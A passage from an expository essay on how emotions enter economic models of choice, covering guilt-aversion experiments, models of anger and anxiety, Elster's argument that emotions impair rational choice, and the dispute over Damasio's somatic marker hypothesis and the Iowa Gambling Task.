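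The gap between 54.2 and 39.6 percent does not show that expectations caused the choices. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A B who meant to roll for some other reason may have assumed that A expected it. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem by telling each B what their own A had guessed. The As did not know that anyone would pass on their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If Bs were averse to guilt, higher guesses should have led to more generosity.

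| Experiment | Pairs | Correlation between A's guess and B's generosity |
|---|---|---|
| B divides 120 Swedish kronor | 84 | −0.075 |
| A invests 50 Norwegian kroner, which grows fivefold, and B decides how much to return | 88 | 0.085 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's die game | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the die game, Bs who rolled had seen slightly lower guesses (41.6 percent on average) than Bs who did not roll (45.7 percent).

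Samples of this size cannot rule out a weak effect. With 88 pairs, for example, the result is still compatible with a true correlation of 0.25 by the usual 95 percent standard. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also object that when Bs learned that the experimenters had kept something from the As, they may have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding.

Another possibility is that guilt and the wish to repay kindness cancelled each other out. Someone who wants to repay kindness should share less when A was confident, because A is doing B less of a favour if A expects to profit. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016), in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal*, looked for separate groups of guilt-averse and reciprocal people but found little evidence of them.

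Promises are also hard to interpret, because people may dislike breaking their word whatever anyone expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated this motive from guilt about disappointing expectations by giving some Bs a new partner after the players had exchanged messages. Only B knew about the switch. If another B had made the new A a promise, A's expectations were just as high, so B should have felt just as guilty about disappointing them, even though B had promised this A nothing. Vanberg found that expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people value keeping promises for its own sake.

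Later experiments on promises have had mixed results, as Stringhi (2024) recounts in *Guilt and Fairness*. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied expectations independently of the promises and found that people who had made a promise tried not to disappoint those expectations. Giovanni Di Bartolomeo and colleagues found support for Vanberg's explanation in 2019 and for the guilt explanation in 2023.

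Stringhi's own experiment compares guilt with the dislike of inequality by doubling A's payoffs and leaving B's alone. In each cell, A's payoff in euros comes first:

| What happens | Equal stakes | Doubled stakes for A |
|---|---|---|
| A does not trust B | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| A trusts and B shares | 8, 8 | 16, 8 |
| A trusts and B keeps | 0, 11 | 0, 11 |

An A who trusts must think B is at least 50 percent likely to share. With doubled stakes, such an A expects at least 8 euros, the most any A could expect with equal stakes. So guilt should make Bs share at least as often when the stakes are doubled. Instead, the proportion of Bs who shared fell from 44.1 to 20.3 percent. Stringhi concludes that Bs cared mainly about equality, since sharing now left them 8 euros behind A.

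The Bs' reports make this result less decisive. On average, they thought A put the probability of sharing at 0.35 with equal stakes and 0.20 with doubled stakes. By those figures, A expected 0.35 × 8 = 2.80 euros from trusting with equal stakes and 0.20 × 16 = 3.20 euros with doubled stakes. Guilt should then have left sharing roughly unchanged, which still does not explain why sharing halved.

Fehr and Schmidt's inequality model cannot easily explain why some Bs continued to share. Suppose a B minds being ahead and being behind equally, with weight w. With doubled stakes, sharing is worth 8 − 8w and keeping is worth 11 − 11w, so keeping is better for any w below 1. If B minds being behind more than being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt allow, sharing is even less attractive. The 20 percent who shared must have had some other motive, possibly guilt.

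*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* puts the average weight on being ahead at 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.27 to 0.40. This weight is the β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, so the estimate is not evidence about whether expectations matter.

Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, found more support for guilt aversion. They inferred Bs' preferences from a questionnaire and, in the main treatment, showed each B's answers to both members of the pair. Guilt aversion was the most common motive, and behaviour and beliefs moved in the direction the theory predicts. But a B whose partner has seen the answers may also want to act consistently with them.

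The experiments suggest that some people try to live up to others' expectations, but they do not establish that this is the main reason people are trustworthy.

### Frustration and anger

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, model anger quite differently. They define frustration as the gap between the payoff a person originally expected and the best payoff the person can still get. In the simplest version of their model, a frustrated person chooses the option with the highest value of:

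own payoff − θ × frustration × the other person's payoff

Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game can either split 10 units equally or offer only 1 and keep 9. If a responder who was certain of an equal split receives the low offer, their frustration is 4, because they expected 5 and can now get at most 1. Accepting is worth 1 − θ × 4 × 9, or 1 − 36θ, while rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects if θ is above 1/36. But a responder who expected the low offer is not frustrated, and accepts it however large θ is. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the responder's expectations make no difference.

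This formula does not make frustration unpleasant. A frustrated person with nobody to hurt chooses exactly as a calm one would. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe the model as "all about action-tendency", the reverse of their guilt model, and accept that leaving out valence may be too restrictive.

The model captures only part of what Elster means by an action tendency, though. In the model, frustration changes what the responder wants, and the responder then compares the options correctly. An urge in Elster's sense might make someone act before comparing the options at all.

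Economists can test for this change in preferences. Before hearing the offer, the responder is calm and would rather have 1 than nothing, so people who decide in advance how to answer a low offer should reject it less often than people who actually face one. Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that Chiara Aina, Battigalli and Astrid Gamba found this difference in an experiment. A simple dislike of inequality would not produce the difference, but anger that stopped people from thinking the decision through would, so the result does not show that angry responders still chose well.

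Plans can even defeat themselves in this model. Suppose the responder thinks the equal and low offers equally likely, and θ is 0.065.

- If the responder plans to accept a low offer, the expected payoff is 3. A low offer then causes frustration of 2, and accepting is worth 1 − 0.065 × 2 × 9 = −0.17, so the responder rejects.
- If the responder plans to reject it, the expected payoff is only 2.5. A low offer then causes frustration of 1.5, and accepting is worth 1 − 0.065 × 1.5 × 9 = 0.12, so the responder accepts.

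The responder maximises utility correctly at every step, though an observer might attribute this wavering to anger clouding the responder's judgement. Inconsistent behaviour alone therefore doesn't prove Elster right.

Battigalli and colleagues also have to decide whom a frustrated person wants to hurt. They describe a player, Penny, who can strike at Abe, Ben or Don. In the simplest version of their model, she strikes at Don, a bystander who had no choice to make, because she can hurt him most efficiently. In another version, she blames only people who could have prevented her loss, and strikes at Ben, even though he could not have known what would happen. In the last version, she blames only people who she thinks meant to harm her, and strikes at Abe.

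The version based on intentions comes closest to Elster's account, in which anger starts from the belief that someone has behaved badly. Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest that how people assign blame may depend on how tired they are or how much beer they have drunk. This is awkward for a model in which emotion affects only payoffs, since Penny makes a mistake about the facts if she attacks Don because she is too tired to work out who was responsible.

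### Anxiety about the future

Anxiety depends on what people expect while they wait. In a model that Andrew Caplin and John Leahy published in 2001, a person's utility during the wait rises with the mean of the future payoff and falls with its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Wälde and Moors note that a high enough mean payoff can turn anxiety into pleasant suspense.

Suppose Laura, the investor, is again considering a stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 10, so its variance is 100. If anxiety while she waits lowers her utility by 0.02 for each unit of variance, holding the stock lowers it by 2. If we ignore the comfort of a higher mean, she will buy the stock only if it returns at least 2 more on average than cash, even if she does not otherwise mind risk. Caplin and Leahy use this idea to help explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets. People who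 buy safe assets accept a lower return in exchange for peace of mind.

Laura's anxiety disappears if she learns the result as soon as she has bought the stock, although the possible gains and losses are the same. In standard expected utility theory, early news is valuable only to someone who can act on it. Here it is valuable because it ends the wait, so no function of Laura's final wealth can represent her preferences. This formula implies that early news reduces anxiety on average, so it doesn't fit someone who would rather put off hearing a medical test result.

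Laura actually feels this anxiety, unlike the guilt that B avoids by sharing. But the anxiety influences her decision only as a foreseeable cost of owning the stock. In the model, it neither gives her an urge to sell in a panic nor makes her overestimate the likelihood of losses.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that all the work they know of in psychological game theory assumes that players are rational. In an interview reported in Legramanti's *Psychological game theory* (2022), Battigalli says that anxiety and anger "can hamper rational thinking" and that the current theory cannot model such effects. He hopes that work on specific applications will lead to a theory that can.

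## Elster's objection: emotions also impair the choice

More than twenty years before Battigalli's interview, Elster had put the same worry to economists as an objection. How emotion combines with self-interest was the most important issue in Elster's 1998 article, and his answer was that an emotion plays both a payoff role and a choice role. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, and people will give up other things to have them or avoid them. So they belong among the costs and benefits of an option.
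2. Once the costs and benefits are fixed, a person can still choose well or badly, because a rational act also requires beliefs that fit the evidence and a sensible effort to gather it.
3. Strong emotions affect whether people meet those requirements.
4. So a model in which emotions appear only as costs and benefits is incomplete.

Economists can readily accept that people make mistakes about a fixed set of costs and benefits, but Elster has to show that strong emotions cause such mistakes.

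Elster takes emotional costs and benefits seriously, although he doubts that guilt works quite like a price, since someone who would feel guilty about stealing would also feel guilty about taking a pill to remove the guilt. In his 2007 book he considers the 1994 Winter Olympics in Norway. Economists who added up the building costs and the visitors' spending believe the games lost money. Elster feels certain, though he admits he can't prove it, that they made a huge surplus once the Norwegian public's joy is included. He also sketches a formula in which the pleasure of a victory is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability people gave it beforehand. A win that seemed 10 percent likely then brings 10 units of joy and one that seemed 50 percent likely brings 2, so the expected joy is 1 in both cases. This is the kind of belief-dependent utility that psychological game theorists use.

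To argue that the same feeling can also impair a choice, Elster compares emotion with pain and addictive craving. Someone with a bad toothache will pay a lot to end it, so the pain is a cost, but it also makes it harder to compare dentists. In an ordinary trade-off, wanting one good more does not make a person worse at comparing it with another, whereas pain, craving and strong emotion affect how well a person weighs them. *Strong Feelings* (1999) developed the comparison at book length. Its distributor, Penguin Random House, describes it as an account of how physical processes behind emotions and cravings undermine rationality.

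The comparison between emotion and craving makes it plausible that emotions impair choice, but does not prove it. Elster himself warns against inferring that two states are of the same kind because they have similar effects. Romantic love and amphetamines both bring euphoria, energy and less need for sleep and food, but that does not make them the same kind of state. Evidence that craving impairs an addict's judgement therefore does not show how much anger impairs other people's.

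### One fight, two explanations

In an invented example, someone who has just been insulted can back down, which is worth 50, or fight, which is worth 100 if they win and nothing if they lose. Their true chance of winning is 40 percent, so fighting is worth 40 on average, and a calm person backs down. An angry person fights, which can be explained in at least two ways.

| Effect of anger | What fighting seems to be worth | What fighting is worth |
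|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Hitting back becomes satisfying, which adds 15 | 55 | 55 |
| The chance of winning seems to be 60 percent | 60 | 40 |

Anger can lead the person to fight in two ways that look the same to an onlooker. If it has added 15 to the value of fighting, the person is right to fight. If it has instead made the person overestimate the odds, they give up 50 for something worth 40 and lose 10 on average.

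The explanations differ in what would change the person's mind. Someone who finds hitting back satisfying will fight whenever the chance of winning is above 35 percent, so learning the true odds makes no difference. Someone who has only misjudged the odds needs a chance above 50 percent, and will back down on learning the truth. A short delay will also make this second person back down if they use it to size up the opponent. A delay long enough for the anger to pass is less informative, because the first person would no longer find hitting back satisfying and both would back down. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter therefore has to hold the payoffs fixed.

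In *L'irrationalité*, a summary of his 2007–08 lectures at the Collège de France, Elster warns that an act that looks irrational may just be unselfish. His example is voting, which takes effort even though one vote almost never decides an election. Some people may vote as a gift to society, which can be perfectly rational. Others may half believe that if they vote, people like them will vote too, which is magical thinking. Similarly, a person who gives something up to hurt somebody who insulted them is a counterexample to the claim that people are selfish, but not necessarily to the claim that they are rational.

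### Beliefs that do not fit the evidence

The inflated odds in the fight are a biased belief, which violates Elster's requirement that beliefs fit the evidence. Elster's favourite source on this kind of bias is the novelist Stendhal, who compared falling in love to the way salt crystals form on a branch in the mines near Salzburg. Miners leave a bare branch in an abandoned part of the mine, and months later it is hidden under glittering crystals. In the same way, the lover sees imagined perfections instead of the real person and, in Stendhal's words, "loses his sense of the probable".

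Fear distorts beliefs in the opposite direction. A person walking through a forest at night is frightened by a noise, and then takes sounds they had been ignoring as signs of a threat. Suppose the odds that someone is following them are 1 to 99, and the first noise is suspicious enough that it rightly triples the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent. The next four sounds are ordinary rustling, equally likely whether or not anyone is there, so they should not change the odds. But if fear makes the walker treat each rustle like the first noise, the odds triple four more times, to 243 to 99, and the walker becomes about 71 percent sure that someone is following.

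Fearful beliefs are harder for an economist to explain than hopeful ones. A lover's illusions are enjoyable, so one might say that the lover accepts some inaccuracy in return for pleasure, but Othello's false belief that his wife is unfaithful makes him wretched. Elster admits in the lectures that he has no good explanation for such beliefs either. He dismisses Freud's idea of a death drive as too speculative.

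Emotions can also distort beliefs because they are unpleasant. Envy hurts, and most people are ashamed of it. Elster describes how an envious person may come to believe that a rival got ahead by cheating, which turns the envy into righteous anger. Guilt can lead proud people to blame the person they have harmed. Elster quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca: "Those whom they injure, they also hate".

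In the additive model, the passer-by can reduce guilt by giving the beggar money or by crossing the street. But the passer-by might also become convinced that the beggar is a fraud, which removes the guilt without either action. According to Saha, Elster argues in his 1998 article that dissonance theory is more realistic than the cost-benefit model. On that theory, people who are torn between motives look for reasons that let them keep a good opinion of themselves. An economist can't model believing that the beggar is a fraud as another option to choose, because the belief brings relief only to someone who does not know why they hold it. Elster regards this as a conceptual truth about such processes, but concedes that their nature is largely unknown and that we infer their existence from their effects, as astronomers do with dark matter.

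Elster makes a similar argument about the "warm glow", the pleasure of having done good. Economists sometimes explain gifts by saying that donors are buying this pleasure. Elster replies that donors can enjoy it only if they think they acted for the sake of others. If they acted for the pleasure, they have deceived themselves, so an economist cannot assume both that donors are self-centred and that they are rational. The argument works against that combination, but many donors may care about other people and also enjoy helping them, without any false belief about their motives.

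Most of this evidence is literary. Elster says he reads Stendhal, Proust and Montaigne for hypotheses about causes. He doesn't claim that the explanations in his book are correct, only that they would account for the behaviour if they were true. Novelists also tend to write about overwhelming passions, so their novels are good evidence that emotion can distort belief but a poor guide to how often ordinary irritation does so.

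### Urgency and impatience

An emotion can also lead to a bad choice without biasing any belief, by making the person act too soon. Elster distinguishes urgency from impatience, which people often confuse with it. Impatience is a preference for earlier over later reward, while urgency is a preference for earlier over later action, even when the reward comes no sooner. He illustrates the difference with three choices between options A and B. In each, a calm person picks B and an emotional person picks A.

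| What explains the choice of A | When the person can act | When the rewards arrive | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | A and B at the same time | A's before B's | A 3, B 5 |
| Urgency | A before B | Both at the same time | A 3, B 4 |
| Impatience, urgency or both | A before B | A's before B's | A 3, B 6 |

Suppose an emotional person values a reward that comes one period later at only 55 percent of its size. In the choice between 3 and 5, the 5 shrinks to 2.75, and the person takes A. In the choice between 3 and 4, both rewards arrive together, so discounting shrinks them equally and B stays ahead. Discounting therefore can't explain a choice of A in the second case, and Elster needs a separate concept. For example, if someone writes a furious email on Friday night to a colleague who will not read it until Monday, sending it before Sunday gains no time and loses the chance to improve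 it.

In the choice between 3 and 6, the discount and the urge to act at once can together change the outcome. The same discount reduces the 6 to 3.3, which is still more than 3. Suppose the urge to act at once counts for as much as an extra 0.7 on A's reward. Without the discount, A would be worth 3.7, which is too little to beat either the 6 here or the 4 in the choice between 3 and 4. With the discount, A's 3.7 exceeds the 3.3.

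Urgency matters to Elster mainly because it can cut short the search for evidence, which violates his third condition. He calls the result a low-quality belief, one that rests on too little evidence but need not favour any particular conclusion. He again cites Seneca, who wrote that reason "grants a hearing to both sides" while anger is in a hurry.

In the fight example, anger can impair the choice even when the angry person has the odds right and really would enjoy hitting back. Suppose half of all opponents are weak, with a 70 percent chance of being beaten, and half are strong, with a 10 percent chance. The average is still 40 percent, so with the 15 units of satisfaction, fighting straight away is worth 55. But a moment's look would show which kind of opponent this is. Fighting a weak one is worth 70 + 15 = 85, while fighting a strong one is worth only 10 + 15 = 25, so it would be better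 to back down from the strong one and keep 50. Looking first is therefore worth (85 + 50)/2 = 67.5 on average. The person who strikes at once loses 12.5 units, even counting the satisfaction of hitting back, unless looking first would have lost them at least that much. Here anger both makes fighting more attractive and leads the person to strike without looking, and an economist who recorded only the extra 15 would miss the second effect.

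Urgency also protects biased beliefs. Elster thinks people can believe what they like only within limits set by the facts, so a jealous or infatuated person who kept looking for evidence would often struggle to keep the illusion. Because they act at once, they never see the evidence that would have corrected them.

It can be hard to tell, even with hindsight, whether someone waited long enough. Elster's test case is the restriction of civil liberties by several Western governments after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These governments may have needed to act fast against an imminent danger, or they may have panicked and made further attacks more likely by giving their enemies more reason to hate them. Elster leaves the question open in the 2007 book. In the lectures, he says that the governments' behaviour was probably an emotional reaction that broke the norms of rationality, but the summary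 does not explain what the governments would have learned by waiting.

### Preferences that pass

Some of the emotional effects Elster lists are not irrational by his own standard. He says that we can think of an action tendency as a temporary preference. An angry person's desires may also be excessive. Elster suggests that people seeking revenge want two eyes for an eye, and quotes a Lebanese woman who responded to the killing of 365 Muslims by wishing for the deaths of 730 Christians. An act that carried out this terrible wish could still meet all three of his conditions for rationality.

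Impatience is similar. Elster considers someone who cares little about the distant future and ruins their health, finances and friendships as a result. He would call this stupid but not irrational, because the person may be doing what seems best from their own point of view. So if anger makes a person care less about next year, it has changed their desires, and an economist can represent the change with a heavier discount on future rewards.

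The change may still conflict with what the person wanted before and will want again afterwards, but such a conflict can arise without any emotion. In the lectures, Elster compares it to walking towards a small building with a taller one behind it. From far away the taller one looks taller, but from close up the small one hides it. Suppose, for example, that a person divides the size of a reward by 1 plus the number of months until it arrives. A reward of 3 in two months is then worth 1, and a reward of 5 in three months is worth 1.25, so the person plans to wait for the 5. Two months later, the 3 is available at once and is worth 3, while the 5 is still a month away and is worth 2.5, so the person takes the 3. Elster calls such a reversal "cold" irrationality, since only time has passed. Emotion is therefore only one possible cause of giving in to temptation.

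A clearer failure occurs when people do not foresee that an emotion will fade. Most emotions weaken quickly, but Elster notes that people in the grip of one may believe it will last forever. This belief does not fit the evidence and can lead them to act on a psychic cost that is real but brief. Suppose someone's shame costs them 10 units this month and will halve every month, for a total of 20. Moving to another town would end the shame at once but cost 50, so it is not worth it. If the person expects the shame to stay at 10 for a year, they expect a total of 120, and they move. The same mistake can lead young couples to enter a "covenant marriage", which is harder to leave than an ordinary one. Elster also thinks that some people who killed themselves after a public disgrace might not have done so if they had known that their shame and other people's contempt would lessen.

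But people also misjudge their future feelings when they are fairly calm. In Gilbert's subway experiment, for example, passengers overestimated how much they would regret missing a train by a minute. To attribute this kind of error to an emotion, Elster would have to show that the error is larger in people who are feeling that emotion.

Elster's evidence that emotions fade is suggestive at best. After the attacks of 2001, the number of young American men who expressed an interest in joining the army rose by half, but enlistment hardly increased. Elster points out that enrolment takes several months, so the emotion could have passed by then. But expressing an interest also takes much less commitment than enlisting, which could explain the gap even if feelings did not change. Interest hardly rose among young women, and Elster sees no obvious explanation for this.

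Elster thinks that a temporary preference and a clouded belief make each other worse more often than they cancel out, as they would if an angry person were too confused to carry out a rash act. Ignoring an insult carries the least risk, taking revenge after waiting for a good moment carries more, and striking back at once carries the most. Montaigne advised avengers to calm down first so that the blow would be better aimed. Elster replies that this overlooks a paradox, since someone who has calmed down may no longer want revenge, while someone who still wants it may be too angry to carry it out well.

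### When emotion helps

Elster accepts that emotion can improve a choice when haste is useful. Physical danger is the obvious case, but he also gives a less obvious one. Calm people tend to focus more on money they have to hand over than on losses they will suffer by doing nothing. Suppose a precaution costs 2 and removes a 5 percent chance of losing 100. It prevents an average loss of 5, but a calm person may balk at the price. A frightened person who pays without thinking does better on average.

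Elster holds that the better outcome does not make this choice rational, just as it does not make the leap away from a snake rational. In the lectures, he adds that quick emotional responses imitate rational choice imperfectly, and that evolution did more for rational choice by giving people a general ability to form sound beliefs and weigh their goals. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) puts more weight on the survival of strong emotions. It argues that they must still serve some adaptive function, because evolution could have shaped humans to decide by cold calculation alone, and some people are already much less emotional than others. That could well be true without contradicting Elster, because a response that helps on average over a lifetime can still lead a person to misread the evidence on a particular occasion.

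In a related defence, economists argue that people may not calculate as the models assume, but competition drives out those who choose badly. The survivors therefore behave as if they had calculated. Elster considers this argument extremely weak because economic conditions change too fast for competition to have this effect, and most choices are not part of any contest that eliminates the losers. His reply seems right for the passer-by and the beggar, since people face no market penalty for giving too much out of guilt. It is less convincing for professional investors, who can lose their clients if they trade in a panic.

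Elster does not think that people should always deliberate more. He calls the temptation to apply rational calculation where it does not belong "surrationalité" (over-rationality). He also does not think that emotional people stop choosing. In the 2007 book he calls the concept of choice "fundamental" and concludes that the alternatives to it can only supplement it. An angry person who fights a weak opponent, for example, may well run from a much stronger one. On his view, emotion leaves such trade-offs in place but can make people worse at them, and he doubts the neurologist Antonio Damasio's case that people need emotions to decide well.

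### How Elster's view changed

Elster began as a sympathetic critic of rational-choice theory. He wrote about emotions and social norms in a 1994 article, and made the relation between emotion and rationality the main subject of another in 1996. In his 1998 article, which contains the objection, he addressed economists directly and complained that economists and psychologists who studied emotions had worked in almost total isolation from each other. Besides the conflict between emotion and self-interest, he asked whether people can choose their emotions, and raised the possibility that emotions might sometimes settle a choice when rationality does not.

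Elster published *Strong Feelings* and *Alchemies of the Mind* in 1999. Miller, who reviewed *Alchemies* in the *London Review of Books*, describes it as an attempt to add emotions to the more purely rational-choice style of Elster's earlier book *Sour Grapes*. He also found that its five long essays develop many related themes rather than argue for a single thesis. By 2007 Elster was writing that rational-choice theory "has less explanatory power than I used to think", and he doubted that real people perform the calculations found in the appendices of economics journals. He also gave urgency a prominent place and remarked that other writers discussed it less often than impatience.

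In the lectures, Elster criticises rationality as an explanation of behaviour but still regards it as a norm that holds across cultures and periods. He adds that people want to be rational, which is why they look for ways to protect themselves against their own weakness of will. A person who resolves to sleep on an angry letter, for example, already understands that anger can impair a choice.

Petit (2023), in *Emotion Theory and Economic Analysis*, calls Elster's 1998 article a seminal review and describes an abundant literature that followed. But Elster never turned the objection into a model that could compete with the ones he criticised. He offers separate mechanisms and accepts that the alternatives to rational choice do not form a unified theory, though he denies that this is a decisive objection to them. An economist who knows the formula for guilt can calculate how much a passer-by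 will give, but cannot use Elster's mechanisms to predict whether an insulted person will misjudge the odds, fail to look at the opponent, or simply enjoy the fight.

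## The view that emotions help people choose

A third group of writers agrees with Elster that emotions affect how people choose as well as what the options are worth to them, but argues that emotions often improve the way people choose. In *The multiplicity of emotions*, Pfister and Böhm (2008) reject the common view that emotions disturb an otherwise unemotional process of choice. They argue that emotions provide information about pleasure and pain, speed up choices under time pressure, draw attention to what is relevant, and keep people committed to decisions they have made. Each of these ideas has an older and more detailed version.

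### Ending deliberation

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that reason often cannot settle what to do. Two options may be equally good. More often, a person cannot tell which of countless facts are worth considering, or when to stop considering them, as with Elster's berry picker. On his view, emotions help settle the choice by making a few things stand out and pushing the rest out of mind.

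The neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient who seems to have lacked the help that emotions give in choosing. Offered two dates for his next appointment, the man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

Elster, who raised a similar possibility in 1998, replies to de Sousa and Damasio that a person can reach a decision without reaching the best one. A coin toss, for example, would also have ended the patient's half hour of deliberation.

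Whether it is good to stop deliberating early depends on how much the options differ. Suppose two options are worth 20 and 18, and finding out which is better takes effort worth 3. Picking at random yields 19 on average, while finding out yields 17, so it is better to pick at random. If the options are worth 20 and 8, picking at random yields only 14 on average, while finding out still yields 17. An emotion that cuts deliberation short therefore helps when the options are close in value and does harm when they are far apart, unless it also points towards the better one.

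Some evidence suggests that feelings guide people well in everyday choices. Pham, in *Emotion and Rationality*, cites an experiment in which people chose a poster. Those who first put into words why they liked or disliked each one were later less satisfied with their choice than the others. But liking a poster is itself a feeling, so it isn't surprising that feelings are a good guide to it. Damasio claims that feelings also guide people in choices about money.

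### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made poor decisions in their personal and social lives. He explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an option turns out badly, a person stores the emotional reaction along with the memory of the option. When they consider the option again, the reaction returns, either as a change in the body or as the brain's imitation of one, and works as an "alarm bell" against choosing it. Good outcomes leave a marker that draws the person toward the option, and either kind of marker can work without the person being aware of it.

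In this account, the flash of unease is information about how much money the option is likely to bring, whereas in the additive model it would be a cost to weigh against that money.

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game to test such patients. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes the rules. Players start with a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card brings a gain, but some also bring a loss, and players cannot predict which ones.

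| Decks | Gain per card | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

The decks that pay more on each card therefore lose money overall. At these rates, 100 cards from A and B would lose 2,500 dollars, and 100 cards from C and D would gain 2,500 dollars.

In the best-known experiment with the game, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the Iowa group measured players' skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes them sweat. The group also stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain what was wrong with the bad ones by about card 80. But according to the group, these players had begun to prefer the good decks, and to sweat when about to choose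 from a bad one, before they had even a hunch. The patients sweated after wins and losses but not in anticipation, and they chose badly. Some kept choosing badly after they had worked out which decks were bad.

### What the players knew

The experimenters in 1997 had asked only open questions, such as what the players could tell them about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students more specific questions. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would choose if they could have only one. From card 20, when the questions began, most of them could name one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. They named one of these decks more reliably than they chose cards from them.

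"So far" matters because the bad decks start well. One of them pays out nine times in a row before a loss of 1,250 dollars. In a reply to the Iowa group, Maia and McClelland (2005) therefore also checked when the students recognised C and D as the good decks. At least 80 percent of the students had done so by card 50.

Maia and McClelland do not claim to have proved that this knowledge guided the students' choices. Bechara and colleagues answer that their hypothesis never required players to be ignorant. Because some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, Bechara and colleagues conclude that something else must turn knowledge into action. They see the same gap in the students, who chose less well than their knowledge allowed. Maia and McClelland explain the students' gap more simply, saying that a sensible player who is still unsure will sometimes try the other decks to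 learn more about them.

Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured sweating and knowledge together in 32 people. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Fernie and Tunney found no difference in how much players sweated in anticipation of good and bad decks before that point. They add that the difference reported in 1997 was never statistically significant.

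One of their results fits Damasio's view better. Before players showed any knowledge, those who later did so sweated more after losses from the bad decks than after losses from the good decks. The other players did not show this difference. Emotional reactions to losses may therefore help people learn, even if they give no advance warning. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a recent review, describes a similar version of the hypothesis, in which emotion comes before explicit knowledge and contributes to it.

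Sweating is also a weak and ambiguous signal. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and success in the game, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Maia and McClelland describe a version of the game in which the good decks had more variable results, and players sweated more before choosing from them but still preferred them. Sweating may track uncertainty rather than danger. The Iowa group suggested that it reflected attraction in this version, but if sweating means "avoid" in one game and "approach" in another, players need further information to use it as a guide.

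### What the patients lack

Elster replies that Damasio's patients show only a correlation. They lack both normal emotions and good judgement, but the injury could have damaged each separately.

Later experiments make this more plausible. Because the bad decks start well, players have to give up an early preference for them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer had this early advantage, and patients with the same kind of brain damage then played about as well as healthy people. If a lack of somatic markers had caused their bad choices, they should still have struggled. They could apparently learn which decks were bad but had trouble giving up their early preference for them.

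Bechara and colleagues respond that abandoning a habit itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland doubt this, because the damaged prefrontal area connects both to the centres that control sweating and other bodily reactions and directly to the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections causes the same trouble with abandoning habits. A prefrontal injury could therefore cut both sets of connections, leaving a patient who neither sweats nor switches decks, even if sweating plays no part in switching.

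Pham raises a different problem, which would remain even if Damasio were right about the patients. In the card game, the decks with frightening losses also lose money over time, so acting on fear helps players. In other settings, risky options pay better on average, and patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain outperformed healthy people in an investment game of this kind. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotions can also lead to bad decisions. Even in the card game, an emotion is useful only if the cards cause it. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that disgust with an unrelated cause interferes with people's choices in the game.

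### Interrupting one task for another

In 1967, Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people decide with limited time and attention, proposed a more modest role for emotion. People can pursue only a few goals at a time and usually finish with one before they turn to the next. This is efficient until something more urgent comes up, so they need a way to notice danger in the background and interrupt what they are doing. Simon suggested that emotions provide it.

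Such a mechanism can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose someone doing their accounts smells smoke. Getting up to look lowers their utility by 2, while ignoring a real fire lowers it by 1,000. If only one such smell in 100 comes from a fire, ignoring the smell lowers their utility by 10 on average, so getting up every time is better.

But the person doing the accounts can get up while correctly believing that somebody has probably burnt the toast. Simon's argument explains why fear should change what people attend to, but not why fear should make Elster's night walker believe that someone is probably following, or why anger should keep a person from sizing up an opponent before a fight. In those cases the interruption helps only if the person then looks at the evidence properly.

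Strong arousal makes this harder, because it reduces how much information people can hold in mind. Pham notes that this is partly offset when several clues are available, because aroused people tend to drop the less informative ones first and rely more on the best. That would help someone who has to act on one clear sign of danger, but not someone who has to combine many weak signs.

### Making threats and promises believable

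The economists Jack Hirshleifer (1987) and Robert Frank (*Passions Within Reason*, 1988) argued that emotions can be valuable because they make people act against their material interests. Suppose a neighbour can steal crops worth 10 from a farmer, who can punish the theft only at a cost of 15. A farmer who cares only about money will let it go, and the neighbour, knowing this, steals. A farmer with a violent temper would pay the 15 to get even. If the neighbour knows this, he leaves the crops alone, and the farmer keeps them without having to pay the 15.

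Guilt can do the same for promises. In the trust game described earlier, player B gets 10 if A knows that B is prone to guilt, and 5 if B cares only about money.

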